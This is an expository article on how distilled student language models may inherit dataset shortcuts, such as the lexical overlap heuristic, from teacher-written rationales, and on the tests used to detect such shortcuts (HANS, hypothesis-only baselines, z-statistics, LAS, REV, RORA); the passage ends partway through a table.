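# What student models inherit from shortcuts in teacher-generated training data

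## What a student learns from a teacher, and what counts as a shortcut

Many language models, called students, learn from text written by another language model, called the teacher. Developers use this practice, called distillation, mostly to give a small, cheap model some of the skill of a large one. The teacher's text often includes a rationale, which is written reasoning that accompanies an answer and is also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A good rationale can teach a student more than the answer alone. But a teacher sometimes reaches the right answer by a bad method, and its text may then teach the student that method.

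Natural language inference (NLI) offers a simple example. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. The premise "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor saw the lawyer", since the actor may have been looking the other way. But both sentences use the same words, so a model that only checks for shared words will answer "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic. The rule is unsound, but it scores well. In MultiNLI (MNLI), a large training set with hypotheses written by crowd workers, they counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. They then trained the language model BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of examples built to make such rules fail. On pairs that swap subject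 and object, as in the example above, BERT got 0% right.

### Shortcuts and artifacts

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when the data changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images accurately when they kept this layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. No test set with the original layout could have revealed this, since position and shape give the same answers there.

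Geirhos and colleagues also separate the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model ends up using. Some opportunities come from the world. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a model can identify many photographs of cows by detecting grass. Other opportunities are artifacts, which are patterns that give away the answer and come from how people built the dataset.

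Lexical overlap is partly an artifact in this sense. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read an image caption and wrote three hypotheses: one that the caption entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. Deleting a few words from the caption is a quick way to write an entailed hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. Because the three classes are about equal in size, a model that labels every hypothesis with no new words as entailed would be right about 96% of the time.

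A dataset can contain an artifact that a given model never uses, so finding the pattern in the data does not show that the model has learned a rule based on it.

### From the teacher's text to the student's weights

Rationale distillation trains a student to produce the teacher's rationale as well as the answer. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), distilling the long reasoning traces of strong models in this way has become the main approach to building small reasoning models.

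*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The teacher attempts each question several times (30 in one of the paper's baselines), writing a rationale and an answer each time. A correctness filter keeps only the attempts whose final answer is right, and the student trains on those. At each position in the text, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more probable.

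Write *q* for the question, *p* for the rationale, *a* for the answer and π for the student's probabilities. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log \pi(p_t \mid q, p_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{k}\log \pi(a_k \mid q, p, a_{<k})$$

The first sum, the rationale term, runs over the tokens of the rationale, each of which depends on the question and the rationale tokens before it. The second sum is the answer term, in which the answer depends on the question and the whole rationale. Neither term measures whether the reasoning is valid, so a token from a sound derivation counts the same as one from a lucky guess. The rationale also tends to be much longer than the answer. If the rationale has 500 tokens and the answer has 5, then 500 of the 505 tokens counted come from the teacher's reasoning.

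That leaves the correctness filter as the only check on quality. A teacher that relied on the lexical overlap heuristic would apply it to every MNLI pair it fits, each time explaining that all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. On the counts from McCoy and colleagues, its answer would be right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times, so about 89% of its bad rationales would pass the filter. Worse, the filter would remove all 261 pairs on which the heuristic fails, leaving no counterexamples in the student's data. No real teacher is this consistent, but filtering on answers can make a shortcut look more reliable than it was in the original data.

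The usual comparison is label-only training, in which the student learns from answers without rationales. The rationale term disappears, and the answer depends on the question alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{k}\log \pi(a_k \mid q, a_{<k})$$

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of training directly. Its version of rationale distillation adds a weighted rationale loss to the label loss and treats the two as separate tasks. A prefix on the input determines which task the student performs, so after training it can give an answer without writing any reasoning. With rationales from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, a 220-million-parameter student needed only 12.5% of e-SNLI, an NLI dataset, to beat a label-only student trained on all of it. Rationales evidently teach students a good deal that labels do not, which is why developers train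 on them and why it matters what else students learn from them.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an older form of distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers instead of learning from rationales or single labels. These probabilities contain information that the best answer alone leaves out. For example, a teacher may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. Such ratios indicate how the teacher generalises.

 

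A student can learn a great deal from ratios like these. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the corresponding loss for a language model. For a text so far *c*, with teacher probabilities *r* and student probabilities π over each possible next token *v*, it is

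$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{v} r(v \mid c)\,\log \pi(v \mid c)$$

Training on text keeps only the token the teacher wrote at each position. Developers often have no other choice because, as *SODA* (2026) points out, the public interfaces of closed models return text without probabilities. A teacher that relies on word overlap might give "entailment" too much probability even on pairs it labels correctly. A student trained to match those probabilities would learn this bias, but a student trained only on the labels would not. Results from one kind of distillation may therefore not hold for the other.

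### When a shortcut counts as inherited

If a student trained on a teacher's rationales fails on the lawyer and actor example, it may have learned the heuristic from the MNLI questions or during its earlier training, rather than from the teacher.

Inheritance, as the word is used here, is a student's extra reliance on a shortcut, compared with a matched student that never saw the teacher's text. One way to measure reliance is to take accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and subtract accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong one. Call this gap *G*. Then

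$$\text{inheritance} = G_{\text{teacher's text}} - G_{\text{matched}}$$

Suppose the teacher's student scores 95% on one kind of example and 60% on the other, while the matched student scores 94% and 65%. The gaps are 35 and 29 points, so inheritance is the difference, 6 points. The other 29 points would have been there without the teacher. Inheritance can be negative if the teacher's text makes the student rely less on the shortcut.

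This is narrower than some existing usage. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses "bias inheritance" for the way models trained on synthetic data propagate and amplify the biases in it.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, compared distilled students both with their teachers and with models of the students' own size trained without a teacher. The first comparison shows whether robustness survived distillation. Only the second is evidence of what a student inherited from its teacher, since a small model may rely on a shortcut simply because of its size.

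Pretraining, the initial training on general text, is another rival explanation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) took two pretrained models, fine-tuned each on both models' instruction data, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering the same choice differently when it is reworded. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Cognitive biases are not NLI heuristics, so the result may not transfer, but it is a good reason to start the matched student from the same pretrained model. The study also found some variation between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a small gap between two single runs may be due to chance.

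In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned the same starting models for NLI on either model-written pairs or an equal number of MNLI pairs, without rationales. Word overlap was more common in the model-written data. Training on the MNLI pairs usually led to somewhat better scores on HANS, but the model-written pairs did not consistently cause the decline that Zhang and Pavlick had expected. A student therefore need not inherit much from an artifact in its teacher's text.

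The matched student's training data depends on the effect being measured. A student trained only on labels isolates the effect of adding rationales, while one trained on human rationales isolates the effect of having a model write them. If the label-only student's answers also come from the teacher, as in some of the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, both students have learned from the teacher, and the comparison will miss any shortcut passed on through the labels.

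### Four routes from teacher to student

The task data may already contain the correlation. In MNLI, word overlap helps predict the label regardless of who writes the rationales, so a matched student trained on the same questions could learn the same shortcut. A student inherits the shortcut from the teacher only if the teacher's text strengthens the correlation, for example by stating the heuristic outright. The text could also weaken the correlation by giving a better reason for the same answer. The training method matters too. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) tested distillation on images with planted misleading cues and found that simple methods fell almost to random accuracy on test data, while a more advanced method remained robust.

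The teacher's wording may add a correlation that the task itself doesn't have. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave language models the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A classifier that read only the resulting hypotheses, not the premises, reached 86–96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting people in a swimming pool. Stock phrases in a teacher's rationales could reveal answers in the same way.

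Third, the way the teacher produced the rationale may teach the student a bad habit. When a teacher cannot solve a problem, some developers show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that gets there. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues found that a student trained on these rationales scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test than one trained on rationales written without the answer, although all the rationales had passed the correctness filter. Arguing toward a known answer fails at test time, when nobody supplies one. Something similar can happen when the teacher guides the student token by token. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a teacher with a private outline of the solution sometimes referred to that outline in its guidance, which is of little use to a student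 that does not have it.

Finally, the text may carry a statistical signal that readers cannot see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats. As the title suggests, researchers dispute how general the effect is (LoRA is a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute). The effect is not limited to preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Neither a preference for cats nor skill at counting letters is a shortcut, but if unrelated text can transmit these, it may also transmit shortcuts.

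The cases that follow test these routes. They examine whether teacher-written reasoning passes on shortcuts beyond what the student would have learned anyway, and whether structural constraints stop them. A structural constraint is a requirement, imposed before training, on a rationale's form, its grounding in the source text, whether a program can execute it, or how the teacher produces it. A program that checks each step might well reject "all the words match, so it follows", but it is much less obvious what it could do about a signal hidden in a list of numbers.

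## Tests that find shortcuts in training data

Researchers developed most of the standard tests for shortcuts using human-written NLI datasets. Some tests show that a dataset contains a pattern a model could exploit, and others show that a trained model does exploit one. Only tests of the student can establish that it inherited a shortcut, but tests of the data are easier to run and suggest which shortcuts to look for.

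### Finding artifacts in a dataset

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that gets only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build one. You choose which part to keep, delete the rest from the training and test sets, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test set. In NLI, the usual choice is to keep the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether a premise entails "A man is sleeping" without reading the premise, so a hypothesis-only classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that mostly ignores word order, on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it was right about 53% of the time,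 compared with 35% for guessing.

They traced much of this to the habits of crowd workers. Workers can quickly contradict a caption about almost any activity by writing that the person is sleeping. They can quickly write a hypothesis that the caption leaves open by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". The instructions may have caused some of these habits. The worked example in the instructions turned a caption about two dogs running through a field into a statement about "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Worked examples in a teacher's prompt could cause the same problem.

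A high score shows that the part of the input that was kept predicts many of the labels, but a low score does not rule out shortcuts that depend on both parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. When the premise had code word A, for example, the label was entailment if the hypothesis had B, contradiction if it had F, and neutral if it had D. Neither code word predicted the label on its own, so premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines could not detect the pattern, but a model given both sentences could label every example from the code words alone.

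Something similar happens in the real data. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model now solved 15% of the examples it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". A person would learn nothing useful from the noun, but children in front of cameras are usually smiling in SNLI's captions, so the combination suggests a contradiction.

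A low score can also mean that the whole task is hard. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on it, but a strong model given the full input did little better in the later rounds of collection.

### Testing one word at a time

Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test each word separately to find which ones give the answer away, which a partial-input baseline does not reveal. They argue that no word should predict the label by itself, because understanding language means combining words. They call a task with this property a competency problem. If the task has three equally common labels, each label should account for a third of the examples that contain any given word.

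Let *n* be the number of examples that contain the word, *p* the share of them that have a particular label, and *p*₀ the share expected if the word carries no information. Then

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, so *z* is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds the expected one. Suppose a word appears in 900 examples and 450 of them are labeled contradiction. Then *p* is 0.5, *p*₀ is 0.333 and the standard error is 0.0157, so *z* is about 10.6, a value chance would almost never produce. If the word appears in only 18 examples and 9 are labeled contradiction, the share is the same but *z* is only 1.5, which is weak evidence.

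Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares a label's share among examples containing the word with its share overall. Without a correction for frequency, this measure gives those two words the same score and ranks words that appear only once at the top.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) computed *z* for features of SNLI. The highest value was 140, for the association between lexical overlap and entailment. They counted overlap as present when at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise. The words "sleeping" and "nobody" had values of 81 and 68, both for contradiction.

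These values rise with a word's frequency as well as its bias toward a label, so they don't directly measure the strength of a clue. The word "for" scored 94 for the neutral label, well above "nobody", although "nobody" appears almost exclusively in contradictions and "for" appears throughout the data. A word found only in contradictions would need about 2,300 examples to score 68, while a very common word can reach that score with a modest bias. Some later methods therefore give frequency less weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses the logarithm of a phrase's count, which ranks negations higher and common, uninformative phrases lower.

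### Why large datasets have so many significant words

Gardner and colleagues explain the abundance of artifacts with a simple model of biased collection. Imagine a task with two equally common labels and a word that is equally common under both. The person collecting the data discards a fraction *r* of the examples that combine the word with label 0. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with label 1 is

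$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With *r* at 0.2, that share is 0.556 instead of 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 0.5, but it shrinks the standard error, so *z* grows with the square root of *n*. Here, *z* is about 1.1 when the word has appeared 100 times and about 11 when it has appeared 10,000 times. The same bias has become easy to detect, and a model has had more chances to learn it. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

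This is a particular concern with a teacher model, which can produce as much text as a developer will pay for. Gardner and colleagues suggest that recruiting more writers should help with human data, because personal habits partly cancel out when they differ, but a dataset from a single teacher effectively has only one writer.

The test also produces false alarms. Ross and colleagues counted any feature with *z* above 2 as an artifact. For a word with no real association, chance gives a value that high about 2.3% of the time. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing them all would produce roughly 640 false alarms for each label. Gardner and colleagues avoid this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate (1% in their case) by the number of words tested. That raises the threshold for *z* to about 5.

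The choice of threshold matters little at the top of the SNLI list, where *z* values run from 50 to 140. It matters more for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Ross and colleagues tested whether words in the answer options predict the correct option, and found 43 artifacts, the strongest being "fountain" with a *z* of 3.5. Testing about 1,900 words with no association would be expected to produce 43 by chance, and a Bonferroni threshold for even 1,000 words would be about 4.3. Some of the 43 may be real, but the *z* values alone are not enough to tell which.

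Even a real correlation is not always a flaw. Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost every word will correlate with some label, and that the correlation does not reveal whether changing the word would change the label. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If adding "not" turned half of a dataset's entailments into contradictions and an equal number of contradictions into entailments, the word would have a *z* near zero even though every addition changed the label. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to judge which correlations are dangerous. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that labels depend on many of the features that correlate with them, and that a model that ignored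 those features would be wrong.

### Showing that a model uses the artifact

A model trained on SNLI could learn to exploit shortcuts in the hypothesis, but it also sees the premise and may learn to use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing premises. They chose examples that a simple model could solve, usually from the hypothesis alone. They then kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field. In the edited premise, she rides it across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

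A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times. RoBERTa, a language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on ordinary SNLI, changed its answer to match most of the edits. It was right on 76–90% of examples for five of the six label changes, but on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A hypothesis-only version of the same model had scored 70% on the normal test set, so the data certainly contained artifacts that a model could exploit. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines, such as this one, "agnostic warning signs".

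Gardner and colleagues tested reliance on single words more directly. They gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI and compared words with high and low *z* values for each label. The high-*z* words raised the model's average probability for the associated label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, so the model had absorbed the correlations between words and labels. But one-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

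#### Easy and hard subsets

Another approach is to split an existing test set by whether a shortcut works. Gururangan and colleagues labeled an example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right, and hard otherwise. DIIN, the best of the three NLI models they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This 20.7-point difference is a version of the gap *G* used above to define inheritance.

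Ross and colleagues built their subsets from individual features instead. An example is easy if its artifacts all point to the correct label, and hard if they all point to a wrong one. They excluded examples with artifacts of both kinds, which left only 76 easy and 333 hard examples because most SNLI examples contain several artifacts. If a model scores 90% on the easy examples and 70% on the hard ones, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect heavy reliance on artifacts. But if a student inherits a gap of only a few points, it could easily be noise. Ross and colleagues trained each model several times and averaged the results. They found that training on human-written rationales sometimes makes models more robust and sometimes makes them less robust.

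A gap alone does not prove that a student relies on a shortcut, because the hard examples may be harder for other reasons. Comparing two students on the same subsets largely removes this problem. The hard examples also contain artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in the other two classes and becomes a clue that an example is not a contradiction.

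#### HANS

A challenge set consists of new examples on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three heuristics. Each heuristic after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table, so the counts overlap.

| Heuristic | Rule | A case where it fails | MNLI examples for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 / 261 |
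| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They made 1,000 examples from each template by filling in different nouns and verbs, chosen so that every sentence was plausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

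The four models tested, all trained on MNLI, were almost always right where the heuristics work and scored below 10% on most of the cases where the heuristics fail. A model that was merely confused by the unusual sentences would have scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, while a model that follows the heuristics should score near zero.

McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT was incapable of doing better. Other work had shown that it can match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training on MNLI did too little to encourage BERT to use that ability. Of the 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can fit those by learning a second shortcut, predicting contradiction when only the premise has a negation, and still keep the first.

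HANS can only detect the heuristics its designers thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search by asking a language model to propose surface patterns in the training examples, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. Another language model then edits texts to test whether each pattern affects a classifier's answers.

Such edits give the clearest evidence that a model relies on a cue if they change only that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves a misleading cue to another place in the record but leaves the error where it was, so only the cue can explain a change in the model's answer. An equivalent test for lexical overlap would replace "lawyer" with "attorney" in an entailed hypothesis. If the student stops answering "entailment", it was relying on the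 repeated word.

### What changes when the text is a rationale

If a classifier trained only on a teacher's rationales can predict the answers, that does not by itself prove that the rationales contain a shortcut, because a good rationale is supposed to lead to the answer. Predicting labels from hypotheses alone is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because a hypothesis is not supposed to reveal the label without the premise.

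Human-written rationales usually reveal the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) showed people rationales for CommonsenseQA without the questions and asked them to pick the correct option. They succeeded for 43% of the rationales in one collection, CoS-E, and for 78% in a more carefully written one, ECQA. Most ECQA rationales also supplied background knowledge that helps explain the answer, while most CoS-E rationales did not. ECQA would therefore look worse than CoS-E on a rationale-only baseline, even though its rationales are more informative.

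The *z*-statistic has a similar problem, because there is no reason to expect the words of a sound rationale to be equally common with every answer. The test still makes sense for features that should have no bearing on the answer, such as length or order. Sun and colleagues found that order predicts the answer in ECQA, whose rationales discuss every option but always begin with the correct one. A model could learn to pick whichever option comes first, regardless of the reasons given. Shuffling the sentences removes the pattern.

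Researchers have tried to measure what a rationale contributes beyond revealing the answer. Their three main methods can each help find shortcuts in a teacher's text, though none was designed for that purpose.

#### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, ask whether an explanation helps a second language model, the simulator, predict a model's answer. They train the simulator to predict the answer *ŷ* from the question *x* and the explanation *e*, randomly hiding one or the other so that it learns to use both. They then test it on each example with both, with only the question, and with only the explanation. If the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking the answer.

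Write 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] for 1 if the simulator is right when it has both, and 0 if it is wrong, and similarly for the question alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

Group 1 contains the *n*₁ leaking explanations, and group 0 contains the *n*₀ others. Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 92% to 98%, while 100 do not leak and lower it from 70% to 60%. The ordinary average over all 1,000 is a gain of 4.4 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so the score is the average of +6 and −10, or −2.

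The equal weighting stops explanations that leak from dominating the score, but it makes the result depend heavily on the smaller group. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so the other 3% determine half of the score. If every explanation leaks, group 0 is empty and the score is undefined.

Asking people to rate the explanations might not work better. In the same study, the best predictor of crowd workers' ratings was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

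#### REV

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a vacuous one that merely combines the question and the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They train one evaluator to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale *b*, and another to predict it from *b* together with the real rationale *r*. If these give the answer *y* probabilities *g*′(*y* | *b*) and *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*), the score is

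$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

If the real rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is about 0.41. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing, and a negative score means it lowers that probability. Human rationales averaged 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' judgment of the two collections.

On e-SNLI the average score was only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rationales, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B". The low average could also come from the vacuous rationales, which state whether the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, so the first evaluator can read the label from them. If that evaluator gives the right label a probability of 0.95, no rationale can score above 0.05.

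REV also gives high scores to persuasive rationales for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used it to score rationales from two language models on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their rationales had similar average scores, 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA.

#### RORA

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to stop the evaluator from using the leaked answer at all. Their method has three steps:

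1. They train a small classifier to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and calculate how much each token contributes to its predictions. Tokens with a large average contribution count as leaks. They use a small model on purpose, since it is unlikely to follow the reasoning and will depend on obvious clues.
2. They mask the leaking tokens and have another model fill the gaps once for each possible answer. In a yes/no task, this produces one version of the rationale worded for "yes" and one worded for "no". Both keep the original correct answer as their label.
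3. They train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on each. The rewritten tokens no longer predict the label consistently, so the evaluator has to rely on the rest of the rationale.

The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a model that gets only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it by adding leaks to human-written rationales for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. A good measure should give the first two rows of the table similar scores and the last two much lower ones. The columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

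| Rationale | RORA | RORA without its three steps | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus a statement of the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined |
| The question and answer restated | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| A statement of the answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined |

Only RORA's scores follow the expected pattern. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, and LAS scores a restatement of the question higher than the facts. RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated with human judgments at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

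RORA might catch the stock rationale for the lexical overlap heuristic. If a teacher writes "all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise" only when its answer is "entailment", a small classifier should learn that the phrase predicts the label, and RORA would then discount it. But Jiang and colleagues note that RORA does not measure whether a rationale is factual or consistent. RORA is also poorly suited to finding ECQA's ordering artifact, because its first step flags individual tokens rather than sentence order.

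### From rationales to students

LAS, REV and RORA each use a separately trained model to evaluate the rationales. Their scores measure properties of the text, and a student trained on the same text may learn something different.

The ordering artifact in ECQA would be convenient to test on students. A researcher could train one student on the original rationales and another on the same rationales with their sentences shuffled. Each student would then complete a rationale that starts by rejecting a wrong option, such as "You can't wait alongside a motel". A student that had learned to pick the first option mentioned would tend to answer "motel" even though the sentence rejects it. If the student trained on the original order did this more often than the other, the difference would come from sentence order, since both sets of rationales contain exactly the same words.

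## Inference examples written by language models

The hypothesis-only test, which trains a classifier on hypotheses without their premises, works on both human-written and machine-written examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, used it to test whether language models leave the same kinds of artifacts as crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2 the instructions that SNLI's workers had followed. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. The budget covered about a third of SNLI's training premises, and each model produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs.

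The label of each pair is the one the prompt requested, so the label is wrong if the model's hypothesis doesn't fit it. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. They agreed with only 77.0% of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that dataset. Most of the errors were in pairs labeled as entailments, where they agreed with only 70% of Mistral's labels and 73% of Llama's.

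### A classifier trained on people and tested on GPT-4

They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset: naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, and BERT, which reads words in context. They then tested every classifier on every dataset. Each cell below gives the accuracy of naive Bayes, then BERT. Guessing would score about 0.33.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
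|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.96 |

Classifiers usually do worse on data from a new source, but the ones trained on human hypotheses did far better on GPT-4's hypotheses (top right corner) than on other human ones. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's hypotheses, however, scored only 0.51 and 0.65 on the human hypotheses in SNLI.

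This would happen if GPT-4 repeated some of the crowd workers' habits much more consistently than the workers did. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time when a hypothesis contains a cue it has learned, and 33% of the time otherwise. A score of 0.72 would then mean that 63% of SNLI's hypotheses contain such a cue, and a score of 0.88 would mean that 89% of GPT-4's do. The 95% is an assumption, but another of Proebsting and Poliak's results fits this explanation. Naive Bayes limited to the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

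The hypothesis-only test requires a classifier trained on the dataset being tested. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21–29% and takes them as a sign that the dataset has no simple artifacts. But those scores come from prompting large models that were not trained on the dataset and so could not learn its artifacts. A model that sensibly answered "neutral" whenever it had no premise would average an F1 of about 17% on a balanced dataset, whatever artifacts the dataset contained.

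### Give-away words

Proebsting and Poliak call a word a give-away if at least 80% of the hypotheses that contain it have the same label. The table lists some of the most frequent ones, with the number of times each appears. An asterisk marks a word that also appears in the prompt.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | Humans (128), least (78), activity (47) | tall (418), sad (322), first (298) | sleeping (1,747), Nobody (592), couch* (477) |
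| Llama | person (22,264), People (7,059), outdoors* (2,390) | Someone (4,092), trying (3,023), catch* (622) | celebrity (2,359), actually (2,075), cat (1,973) |
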